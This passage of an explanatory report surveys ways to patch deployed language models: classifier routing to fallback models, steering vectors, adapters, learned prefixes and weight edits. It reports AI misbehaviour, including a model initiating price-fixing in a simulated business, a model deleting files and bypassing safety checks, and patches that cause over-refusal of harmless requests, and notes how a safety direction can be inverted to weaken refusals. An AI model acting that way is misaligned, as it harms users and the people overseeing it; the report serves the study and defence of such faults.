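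Testing is also simpler. A developer can measure many filters' error rates on labelled requests before connecting them to a model, and can later replace a filter without repeating every test of the model.

Finally, the realistic alternative to external safeguards may be not releasing the model. Mowshowitz points out that the public was never going to get Mythos 5 without safeguards. People who complained that about 5 percent of their Fable 5 requests were routed to Opus 4.8 would otherwise have had Opus 4.8 for all of them.

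However, a filter only catches what it was built to detect. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The instructions warned that only the most profitable agents would stay in operation. Only Fable 5 initiated price-fixing, which it described in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". None of this triggered a fallback. Anthropic could add a filter for price-fixing, but the underlying fault seems to be that the model is willing to do things it classes as wrong, and this could appear in almost any subject.

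### Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026

Fable 5 came out on June 9 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers cautiously so it could release the model quickly. They sent most requests about biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8, whatever the user's purpose, so a classifier that a biology student set off was working as intended. On average, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In a separate test where Anthropic tried to elicit misuse, over half of the conversations fell back to Opus.

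Anthropic took a different approach to requests about frontier AI development, such as designing chips for machine learning or building the systems that train large models. According to the original text of the system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness without telling users, through methods such as prompt changes, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which includes adapters). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

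Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) explains in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a user could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology already did.

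Anthropic explained, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, which allowed a quick release with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the new classifiers.

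The hidden safeguard's narrowness was a real advantage, but a smaller one than it seemed. If 0.03 percent of requests get a weakened answer, nearly every bad answer about machine learning is an ordinary mistake, but users can't tell which ones were weakened, so they have reason to suspect them all. Mowshowitz argues that a visible safeguard would do less harm even if it triggered ten times as often. This seems right, especially when the worst outcome for a harmless user is an answer from Opus 4.8.

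The hidden safeguard also made the model harder to assess, because a model running with a steering vector or an adapter is not quite the model its developer tested. When Anthropic revised the system card on June 11, it noted in the changelog that it had removed a footnote about "the alignment properties of models with a prior version of these safeguards". It described the footnote only as no longer relevant and did not reproduce it. Under the new arrangement, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, which has its own system card and alignment assessment.

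Anthropic found that early prototypes of the hidden version caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls apparent distress in the model. It reports that the launched version did not increase apparent distress, but doesn't say in the same passage whether the reasoning failures had stopped completely.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises a different objection, that Anthropic trained Claude towards one standard and then added a part that pushed it the other way. Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, says that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Forethought suggests that companies publish "system specs" covering everything that shapes an answer, because a description of the model alone can be accurate while the product behaves differently.

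On June 12, the day after the revision, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because a US export-control directive had required it to cut off foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. According to SecurityBrief, the classifier blocked a technique described in an Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

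Stricter filters can lower a model's benchmark scores without making the model any worse. In the system card's results from before the suspension, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. The two models had identical weights, but 20.9 percent of Fable's trials set off a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the trial. Opus alone scored 82.7 percent.

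Opus's lower average score may not explain the whole gap. If the flagged trials had been typical and Opus had matched its average on them, the expected score would have been 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7, or about 86.9. Fable's actual score was 2.6 points lower. Some of that difference could be chance, since there were so few tasks. The flagged tasks may also have been unusually hard for Opus, or Opus may do worse when it has to continue another model's half-finished work.

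Outside testers ran into the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself, and at or near the top when Opus answered the ones it refused. When testers counted refusals as failures or scored the two models separately, it ranked significantly lower. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it refused 9 percent. A single score for a routed system therefore means little unless testers also report how often the router intervened and how they scored those cases.

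Anthropic kept the basic design when it updated the model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Fable as the same model as Mythos, with classifiers added.

### Similar questions, different models

When a router uses a threshold, a small change in wording can change which model answers. Suppose a router sends every question that a classifier scores above 0.50 to a fallback model. Two versions of a question that score 0.49 and 0.51 will go to different models, even though their scores are almost the same and the person asking probably sees little difference between them. A single model may also respond differently to a rewording, but a router adds another way for this to happen.

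How much it matters depends on how different the models are. Anthropic describes Fable 5's overall behaviour as generally a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, and those two models differ in more than ability. Anthropic took coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and had each model continue from just before that point. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8 and was more likely to bypass safety checks. With no system prompt, Opus 4.8 refused more harmless requests than Mythos 5, though still only 0.35 percent of them. A user whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 may therefore get an assistant that is less capable but more careful with their files.

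Testing each model separately can't show how consistent a system that routes between them is. Anthropic's automated audit measures whether a model behaves similarly when the same or a similar scenario recurs, and Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both score high. But two models can each be perfectly consistent and still behave differently from each other, which makes the system inconsistent wherever the router switches between them.

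The main audit tested Mythos 5 alone, in about 2,900 investigations. Anthropic also ran a lighter audit of Fable 5 with its safeguards and fallback in place, with about 440 investigations, all about misuse. Fable appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8, which is good evidence that the safeguards served their main purpose, but not evidence about consistency. Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic for running its agentic safety tests only on Mythos 5, since most people use the version with safeguards.

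Long tasks make a switch more likely. If a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests, and its errors are independent, a task with 50 requests has a 39 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure is probably lower, because errors within one task tend to cluster, but the fallback in one in five Terminal-Bench trials suggests that the problem occurs in practice. The switch can also come late in a task. On ExploitBench, a test of the ability to attack software, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. If a false alarm comes that late in a legitimate project, the fallback model has to continue from the original model's plan, which might differ from the one it would have produced.

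The route also depends on how the user reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 goes to Opus automatically and the user sees a notice. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though developers can turn on fallback. The same question can therefore be answered by Fable, by Opus or not at all.

Even the fallback model can change, because the system card specifies the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch. Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24. Under a rule like this, answers to flagged questions can change from one day to the next even when nobody has altered Fable's weights, prompt or filters.

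A developer could measure these effects fairly easily by collecting pairs of near-identical requests that fall on opposite sides of the threshold and comparing the answers. For the health assistant, each pair might ask about the same two medicines in different words. If one version gets a clear warning and the other gets reassurance, the company should lower the threshold or change the fallback model, because a notice identifying which model answered won't help a patient who has already followed the wrong advice.

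## Correcting activations with steering vectors

A steering vector shifts the activations inside a single model, so slightly rewording a request can't send the user to a different model. Anthropic named steering vectors among the methods for its hidden Fable 5 safeguard, but nearly all the public evidence on steering comes from much smaller open models, because outsiders can't access a closed model's activations.

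### Making a vector

Suppose the company wants its health assistant to warn people more readily. It could make a steering vector in five steps:

1. Collect contrasting examples, such as the same question about two medicines followed by the start of a warning in one case and the start of a reassurance in the other.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations, h, at one layer. For each token, these are a list of up to several thousand numbers.
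3. Subtract the average for the reassurances from the average for the warnings. The difference is the steering vector: v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋). Developers often rescale it to length 1.
4. Add a multiple of the vector at that layer whenever the model answers a user: h′ = h + αv.
5. Adjust α and the choice of layer on fresh examples, until the warnings appear and the answers still read well.

The subtraction works because whatever the two sets have in common, such as the subject of medicine, cancels out. But any other difference between them stays in, so if the warnings are also longer than the reassurances, the vector will probably make answers longer too. A large and varied set of pairs helps. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) made a refusal vector from 10,000 pairs by combining 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings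 for refusing or complying, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me".

A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Some methods instead remove the activations' entire component along v, using h′ = h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1.

If α is too small, steering has no effect, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Between these extremes, raising α still makes answers address the user's instruction less well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found this with every steering method in *AxBench*, where they tried 14 strengths for each concept they steered towards. Still, steering is quick compared with training. Lee and colleagues say that most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and most of that time is spent searching for good settings.

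### Steering only some requests

Plain steering changes every answer, including those that needed no correction. When Lee and colleagues added a refusal vector to a small model, the model refused to name two countries that use the euro. They proposed *conditional steering*, which adds the vector only when a detector fires.

The detector uses a second vector, c, made from contrasting prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. It compares c with the model's current activations by their *cosine*, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The formula becomes h′ = h + gαv, where the gate g is 1 if the cosine passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. A developer can combine several conditions, for example to make the model refuse requests about either adult content or stereotypes. With a condition in place, the small model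 did answer the question about the euro, although the first country it named was the European Union, which isn't a country.

A condition of this kind is a filter inside the model, so its threshold involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. It also brings back the sudden jump in behaviour between similar wordings. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) replace the switch with a gate that can take any value from 0 to 1 and changes from token to token. They report that this reduces toxic output more than on-off conditional steering does, with less loss of performance. The gate should also make the model more consistent, since a small change in wording should usually change the steering only slightly.

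### How a push on one behaviour moves another

A steering vector can have off-target effects if it isn't perpendicular to the direction for another behaviour. Suppose the direction u for warning people and the direction r for refusing to answer both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.3. In two dimensions, u could be (1, 0) and r about (0.3, 0.954). A push of 4 along u adds (4, 0) to the activations, and the component of this along r is 4 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.954 = 1.2. A developer who wanted more warnings has therefore also moved the model 1.2 units towards refusing. If the cosine were −0.3, the same push would move the model 1.2 units away from refusing, which might be worse.

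The obvious remedy is to subtract the overlap and steer along u − 0.3r, which is at right angles to r. A push of 4 along this direction still adds 3.64 units of warning but adds no refusal.

But this holds only at the layer where the developer adds the vector. Later layers combine the activations nonlinearly, so the effect of a push depends on what else is present. Suppose the warning and refusal directions are at right angles, and a later unit adds the amounts of the two, subtracts 5, and outputs the result as extra refusal if it is above zero. For a request with 1 unit of warning and 2 of refusal, the result is −2, so the unit outputs nothing. After a push of 4 along the warning direction, the result is 2, so refusal doubles from 2 to 4. For a request with 1 unit of warning and no refusal, the result after the same push is 0, so refusal doesn't change. The side effect therefore appears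 only on some requests, even though the cosine between the two directions is zero in every case.

According to *ORBIT* (2026), the vectors for the same two attributes can be nearly at right angles in one layer and strongly opposed in another. Moving to another layer therefore changes the side effects the developer gets, but doesn't avoid them.

### Side effects in practice

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured side effects with 18 sets of test questions covering nine aspects of safety, including refusal, bias, hallucination and social behaviour. They applied five steering methods to three open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Some vectors removed refusals and others reduced hallucination or bias. After each intervention, they tested the other aspects of safety as well as the targeted one.

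They used two scores. *Effectiveness* is the share of the possible improvement that the steering achieved: (new score − old score) / (1 − old score), averaged over the target's tests. Going from 60 to 80 percent counts as 0.5, because it closes half the gap to a perfect score. *Entanglement* measures how much scores on the other tests changed, calculated as the square root of the average squared change. If there were three other tests and their scores changed by 0, +3 and −4 points, entanglement would be √(25/3), or about 2.9 points. Improvements count as much as losses, which is reasonable because the patch was supposed to leave those behaviours alone.

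Steering hardly affected reasoning, with entanglement below 2 percent in every case. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or encouraging them to keep chatting, were the most vulnerable, with performance falling by 76 percent in the worst case. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political leanings by up to 28 percent to the left in one case and 25 percent to the right in another.

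The results on removing refusals are weak evidence about patches, because removing refusals is an attack on a model's safety that few developers would use as a repair. Siu and colleagues didn't test adding refusals, because adding a refusal vector to every request makes the model refuse everything. But developers would want to reduce hallucination. Steering Llama-3.1-8B away from answers that contradict a supplied document left it partly willing to help with harmful requests, far more openly biased and worse at moral questions, even when the steering was conditional.

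Conditional steering did help elsewhere. When Siu and colleagues chose the most effective vector without limiting how much it disturbed ordinary answers, entanglement often more than doubled. For refusal, adding a condition kept nearly all the effectiveness and brought entanglement back to about the level of the more cautious settings. It did poorly for bias, because questions that reveal bias look much like ordinary questions and the condition triggered steering when it shouldn't have. Conditional steering therefore seems best suited to local faults with a recognisable subject, such as dangerous combinations of medicines, and less suited to faults like a reluctance to give unwelcome news, which could show up almost anywhere.

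General tests can miss damage to a model's behaviour on requests similar to the target. For each harmful request that a model had answered, *PatchBench* has 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours, five that copy the request's structure and five that reuse its alarming words. Its tests covered steering methods, including conditional ones. Over-refusal of the harmless neighbours could be severe even when the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

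Models also seem easier to steer towards bad behaviour than good. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audited 53 character traits and found that the most responsive to steering in one model included being hyperbolic, impolite and prone to hallucinate. Steering the same model to be more respectful or dependable slightly lowered its scores for those two traits, probably because post-training had already brought out the good traits and left little to add. A developer who wants a more dependable assistant may do better to identify the particular bad habit and subtract its vector.

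### Can developers predict the side effects?

If overlap between directions causes side effects, a developer could check each new vector against the refusal direction before using it. Researchers disagree about whether this works.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six open models towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, then sent them harmful requests with simple jailbreaks, such as an order to begin the answer with a set sentence. Depending on the trait, steering raised the share of successful attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The meaning of a trait did not reliably predict its effect. For example, fewer attacks succeeded when a model was steered to coordinate with other AIs. The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction predicted the effect much better,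 explaining at least 85 percent of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, though almost none in the smallest.

These figures are very high, but they describe the attack with the clearest effect, and the published statistics suggest that each rests on only about nine vectors. Li and colleagues also tested for causation by removing the part of each vector that overlapped with refusal. In the five larger models, this typically reduced the effect on attacks by only 15 to 25 percent, much less than expected if the overlap were the whole cause. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers may regenerate the removed part.

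Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a much larger set of behaviours. They steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time and at five strengths. Another model scored the answers, about 128,000 per steered model, for 67 behaviours on a scale that mostly ran from 1 to 4. Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a reliable side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. These effects were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in a random direction moved scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects were not just the result of disturbing the model.

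Cosines between the steering vectors explained at most 23 percent of the variation in these side effects. One reason is that two traits often don't affect each other equally. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both results. Overlap with the refusal direction also failed to predict changes in refusal. On the model examined most closely, the correlation between the two was between 0.01 and 0.24.

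Both results could be right. Li and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks, whereas Ong and colleagues measured behaviour on ordinary and borderline requests without jailbreaks. The two studies shared only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Developers have reason to worry about a strong overlap with refusal, but they can't take a weak overlap as evidence of safety.

Ong and colleagues also offer a better way to predict side effects. They train a probe to recognise each behaviour from activations at a later layer, and fit a matrix W that estimates those activations from the ones at the steered layer. The predicted side effect of steering along v is the dot product of Wv, the estimated change at the later layer, and r, the behaviour's probe. The method needs fewer than 2,100 ordinary answers and no steered ones. For the largest side effects it predicted, it got the direction right 68 to 78 percent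 of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size. The method is useful for deciding what to test first, but it is wrong too often to replace testing.

A single pattern, running from terse answers to elaborate ones, also accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in the side effects. This is mildly encouraging for coherence, because if most side effects amount to "it elaborates more", a description of the model can use that phrase instead of listing each one as an exception. The phrase doesn't cover everything, because about half of the reliable side effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed that pattern from the data.

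### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues compared the main ways of changing a model's behaviour on two small Gemma models. They tried to make the models mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in answers to unrelated instructions, and repeated this for 500 concepts. Another model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for addressing the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that got zero on any of them got zero overall.

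| Method | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a small trained change to activations that depends on the input | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering vector found by training | 0.543 |
| Difference of means, as in the five steps above | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

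The simple steering vector, a difference of means, did badly compared with prompting, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference of means did not improve overall. However, the same vectors recognised text containing a concept at least as well as a model asked to look for it. This is encouraging for conditional steering, which needs a detector, and for probes in general.

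A *sparse autoencoder*, in the last row, splits activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that Wu and colleagues underrated it. They used a better procedure for choosing and labelling features and came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark.

Trained steering methods have also improved, and some now beat prompting on the AxBench measures. To test whether this advantage holds once side effects are counted, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models using 15 measures, including knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage elsewhere. One of the strongest, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.30 points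 out of 2 on the larger model, but lost an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale of side effects.

Their test with other languages shows how a patch can do damage that a developer would miss by checking only for the target behaviour. On the smaller model, the simple steering vector brought out the concept about as strongly in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English. But it reduced how well answers addressed the instruction by 0.61 points in those languages, up from 0.27 in English. The vector kept only 46 percent of its benefit in the new languages, compared with 92 percent for LoRA and all of it for prompting.

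Fine-tuning has an advantage over a fixed steering vector because its effect depends on the input, while the vector adds the same change every time. Adila and Cooper point out in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* that a steered model would match a fine-tuned one if one could add, for every token, the exact difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. Their early results with trained, input-dependent steering are promising, and in a few cases this steering beat LoRA on models with about a billion weights.

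Most of these comparisons favour prompting, partly because they test easy requests, such as mentioning a bridge, which small models usually follow. Neither AxBench nor the newer suite tests the harder case of a fault that persists when the prompt forbids it, like the cheating that Zhao and colleagues found. Steering might do better there, but prompts can override it, as explicit personality descriptions consistently did in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025). A user who tells the health assistant to be relaxed and cheerful might therefore cancel a vector that makes it warn people.

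### Steering during training

Some researchers combine steering with training to reduce the side effects of steering. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) describes training an adapter while random steering vectors disturb the model, and penalizing any difference between the disturbed model's outputs and the original's. A vector added later should then do less damage. But this changes the weights, and leaving them unchanged is one of the main attractions of steering.

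A different approach uses the vector only during training. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes software that makes steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, making things up, and "evil". Given only a trait's name and description, the software writes prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, then takes the difference in activations. The researchers fine-tuned two open models on data that induces these traits, including wrong answers to mathematics problems, and compared two ways of using the vectors to prevent the harm.

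Subtracting the vector while the trained model ran reduced the bad traits but also made the model less capable, as measured by MMLU. *Preventative steering* instead adds the vector for the bad trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose that fitting the data takes 3 units of flattery. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights learn all 3. If the vector already supplies 3 units, the weights have none left to learn, and once the developer removes the vector, the model flatters no more than it did before fine-tuning. Real training is less exact than this example, but the method did limit the bad traits, with little or no loss on MMLU.

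The difference in side effects makes sense, because steering at run time disturbs the calculation behind every answer for as long as the patch is in place, while preventative steering leaves a finished model that runs undisturbed. But MMLU is a weak test of side effects, as *PatchBench* found, so a model trained with preventative steering still needs a held-out audit. The method makes retraining safer, but it can't repair a model already in service unless the developer goes back to earlier weights and trains again.

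The same vectors can screen data before training. Anthropic used them to score samples from a large collection of real conversations, and models trained on the highest-scoring samples for a trait showed more of that trait. A language model used as a judge had not flagged some of these samples. For example, training on requests for romantic roleplay tended to make models more sycophantic, and training on answers to vague questions tended to make them fabricate more. Screening could prevent a fault that would otherwise need a patch, but somebody has to think of the trait first, and OpenAI had little reason to make a vector for goblins before GPT-5.1.

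## Correcting weights with adapters and small edits

Unlike a fixed steering vector, a correction to the weights can change activations differently depending on the input, because the model multiplies its activations by the weights. Developers can make one without retraining the model, by training a small adapter or calculating an edit to a few matrices.

### How an adapter works

Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. At each matrix W, the model multiplies the incoming activations x by W to get Wx. The usual kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W and adding the product of two thin matrices:

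W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Together they have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78 percent as many as W. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.

The simplest case is rank 1, where A is a single row and B a single column. A measures how strongly one pattern is present in the activations, and the adapter adds B scaled by that strength. A rank-1 adapter is much like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. In the health assistant, A might detect mentions of two medicines together, and B might push the model towards a warning. A rank-16 adapter has 16 such pairs, and developers usually adapt many matrices at once.

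Adapters save a lot of storage. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

But a small file can change behaviour a lot. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the adapter for a model with 7 billion weights to 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a set of mathematics word problems from 76 to 91 percent, while training them on example answers raised it only to 83 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to examples making the adapter learn every detail of the text, whereas a reward identifies the part that matters.

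Thirteen numbers can't hold much mathematics, so the adapter probably brought out an ability the model already had. A small patch could bring out something unwanted in the same way. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes earlier work in which a single rank-1 adapter made a model misbehave broadly, though the paper questions how robust this effect is. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that, in one model, an adapter produced broad misbehaviour but fine-tuning all the weights on the same data did not.

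An adapter can also match full fine-tuning on the intended task but differ from it in other respects. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* cites research showing that well-configured adapters matched full fine-tuning with about 67 percent of the computation. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025) that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, so equal scores on the task are weak evidence of equal side effects.

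### Learned prefixes

A learned prefix works like a system prompt, except that training directly chooses the lists of numbers that would otherwise stand for tokens. In LLaMA-2-7B each list has 4,096 numbers, so a prefix of 50 lists has about 200,000 numbers.

Arif and colleagues train the prefix to make a model behave like a safer *reference model*. They need only the reference model's answers, not its weights. The training has two stages:

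1. The reference model answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts the prefix until the original model tends to give the same answers.
2. Each reference answer is then the better half of a pair, with the original model's own answer as the worse half. Training adjusts the prefix to make the better answer relatively more likely.

Both stages are necessary, because the first alone left the model nearly as toxic as before and the second alone made its text much less fluent. The table compares the finished prefix with adapters that were also meant to stop LLaMA-2-7B from continuing prompts with abusive or obscene text.

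| Patch | Trained numbers | Reduction in toxicity | Added cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 0.2 million | 69.23% | 2.5% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 69.23% | 22.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 73.08% | 24% |

Arif and colleagues emphasise that the prefix nearly matched the rank-16 adapter with about 200 times fewer parameters. The rank-1 adapter is a fairer comparison because it achieved the same reduction as the prefix, and it is only about 12 times larger. In practice, the extra compute each method needs at run time matters more than its size. A developer can eliminate an adapter's extra compute by merging it into the weights, but the adapter is then harder to remove. The prefix adds little compute and is easy to remove.

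The prefix also reduced toxicity below the level of the reference model it imitates. On difficult prompts, the share that drew at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts fell from 99.2 to 12.5 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for the reference model. The patch may therefore have learned something broader than intended, such as avoiding whole subjects. The main experiments measured fluency and resistance to jailbreaks, and an additional test found little change in general knowledge, but none of these tests measured whether patched models refuse or evade harmless requests.

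Another of their results is a good reason to run that test. A prefix trained only against gender bias cut the share of prompts with toxic answers from 100 percent to zero, but the text became highly repetitive. Arif and colleagues warn against counting the drop in toxicity as a real improvement. A developer who measured only toxicity would have missed the repetition.

### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

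Fine-tuning a model for a new task can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless. This is a problem for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data, and for organisations that download models fine-tuned by strangers. Two safety patches from 2026 address it.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, designed the first, published in July, for companies that fine-tune models for customers. The patch is a rank-64 adapter. The company trains it once for each original model, by repeating two steps:

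1. With the adapter off, train the whole model on some harmful answers and some ordinary ones, so that it becomes a little less safe.
2. Freeze the model, turn the adapter on, and train only the adapter to refuse harmful requests and still do ordinary tasks.

The adapter learns to work at many stages of damage. The company can then add it to any customer's version of the model in 0.41 seconds.

The researchers tested TRACE on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, using simulated customers. Without the patch, models fine-tuned only on harmful data responded safely to 2 to 18 percent of harmful requests. With it, they responded safely to all of them in all six tests. When the customers' data mixed harmful answers with an ordinary task, the patched models responded safely to 94 to 100 percent of harmful requests, and their scores on the task changed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

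Repeating the two steps was essential. A patch trained only on the undamaged original raised a damaged model's safety rate from about 10 to just 16 percent, and one trained only on the final damaged version didn't help. So a patch can fail on a model with the same design if later training has changed the weights. Sculley and colleagues described the same weakness in correction cascades, where each correction fits only the version it was built on.

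TRACE's effect on refusals of harmless requests is unknown. The adapter learned a single stock refusal, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request", and the researchers leave over-refusal in ambiguous cases to future work. Their ordinary tasks were summarising conversations, writing database queries and solving mathematics problems, none of which looks dangerous. MMLU scores barely changed, but *PatchBench* found that a model can over-refuse severely while its MMLU score stays steady.

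The second patch requires no training. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, run the original, safe model on harmful and harmless prompts and subtract the average activations, just as one would to make a steering vector. This gives a direction v, of length 1, for each layer. They then change the matrices that produce the layer's output:

W′ = W + λv(vᵀW)

Here vᵀWx is the amount the matrix already adds along v, so the patch multiplies that amount by 1 + λ. With λ at 0.2, a matrix that added 5 units now adds 6. With λ at −1, the matrix would add none. Anyone who has the patch can therefore weaken the model's refusals by making λ negative, so Han and Takahashi recommend controlling who gets the directions.

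They applied the patch to 20 models from four families, nearly all public fine-tuned versions. The table shows the average change in percentage points for one of their two preferred ways of calculating v. Higher is better in every column.

| Family | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses to cyber misuse | Harmless requests accepted | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
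| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

Every model family refused more harmless requests after the patch. In the largest models, the share of these requests they accepted fell by nearly a fifth, from 41.1 to 33.5 percent. The tests use harmless requests that look suspicious, so ordinary users would notice a smaller effect. But a health assistant gets many such requests, because a worried parent may ask the same question about a dose as someone planning a poisoning.

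Part of this side effect seems to come from the examples used to calculate v. Many of Han and Takahashi's harmless prompts looked suspicious. They substituted ordinary instructions and tried the new patch on two models that had become more prone to refuse. Both models accepted more harmless requests than they had without a patch, but in one the safety gain shrank from 4.6 to 1.6 points.

Despite the average gains, three of the eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B family got worse overall. The size of the gains is also uncertain, because the three language models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22.4 percent of them. For the small models, relying on a single judge could turn the measured safety gain into a loss.

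TRACE looks far more effective, but the two studies used different models and tests. Only Han and Takahashi measured whether the model refused harmless requests that look suspicious, where a safety patch is most likely to do damage.

### Editing a single fact

A direct weight edit replaces training with a calculation. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a well-known method called ROME. To make a model believe that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME works as follows:

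1. Locate the layer. Run the model on a sentence about the Space Needle's location, then again with noise added to the name, so that it no longer answers "Seattle". Repeat the noisy run, restoring one original activation at a time. The activations that bring "Seattle" back indicate where the model retrieves the fact.
2. Record the *key*, k, which is the input that a matrix in that layer receives when the model reads the name. ROME averages it over several contexts.
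3. Search for a new output, t, that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing it takes the Space Needle to be.
4. Solve for the smallest weight change that turns k into t.

In tests on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the first step pointed to the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the name. In its simplest form, the solution to the fourth step is:

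W′ = W + (t − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suppose W leaves every pair of numbers unchanged, the key is (1, 0), and the new output should be (1, 2). The edit must add (0, 2) to the output for that key. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with the edited key, so its output stays the same. But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps by 0.6, so it gets 60 percent of the change, and its output goes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 2.0). As with steering vectors, overlap causes off-target effects. ROME reduces them by estimating from Wikipedia text which keys are common and choosing the change that disturbs those least.

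Researchers usually test an edit in three ways. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, define them as follows:

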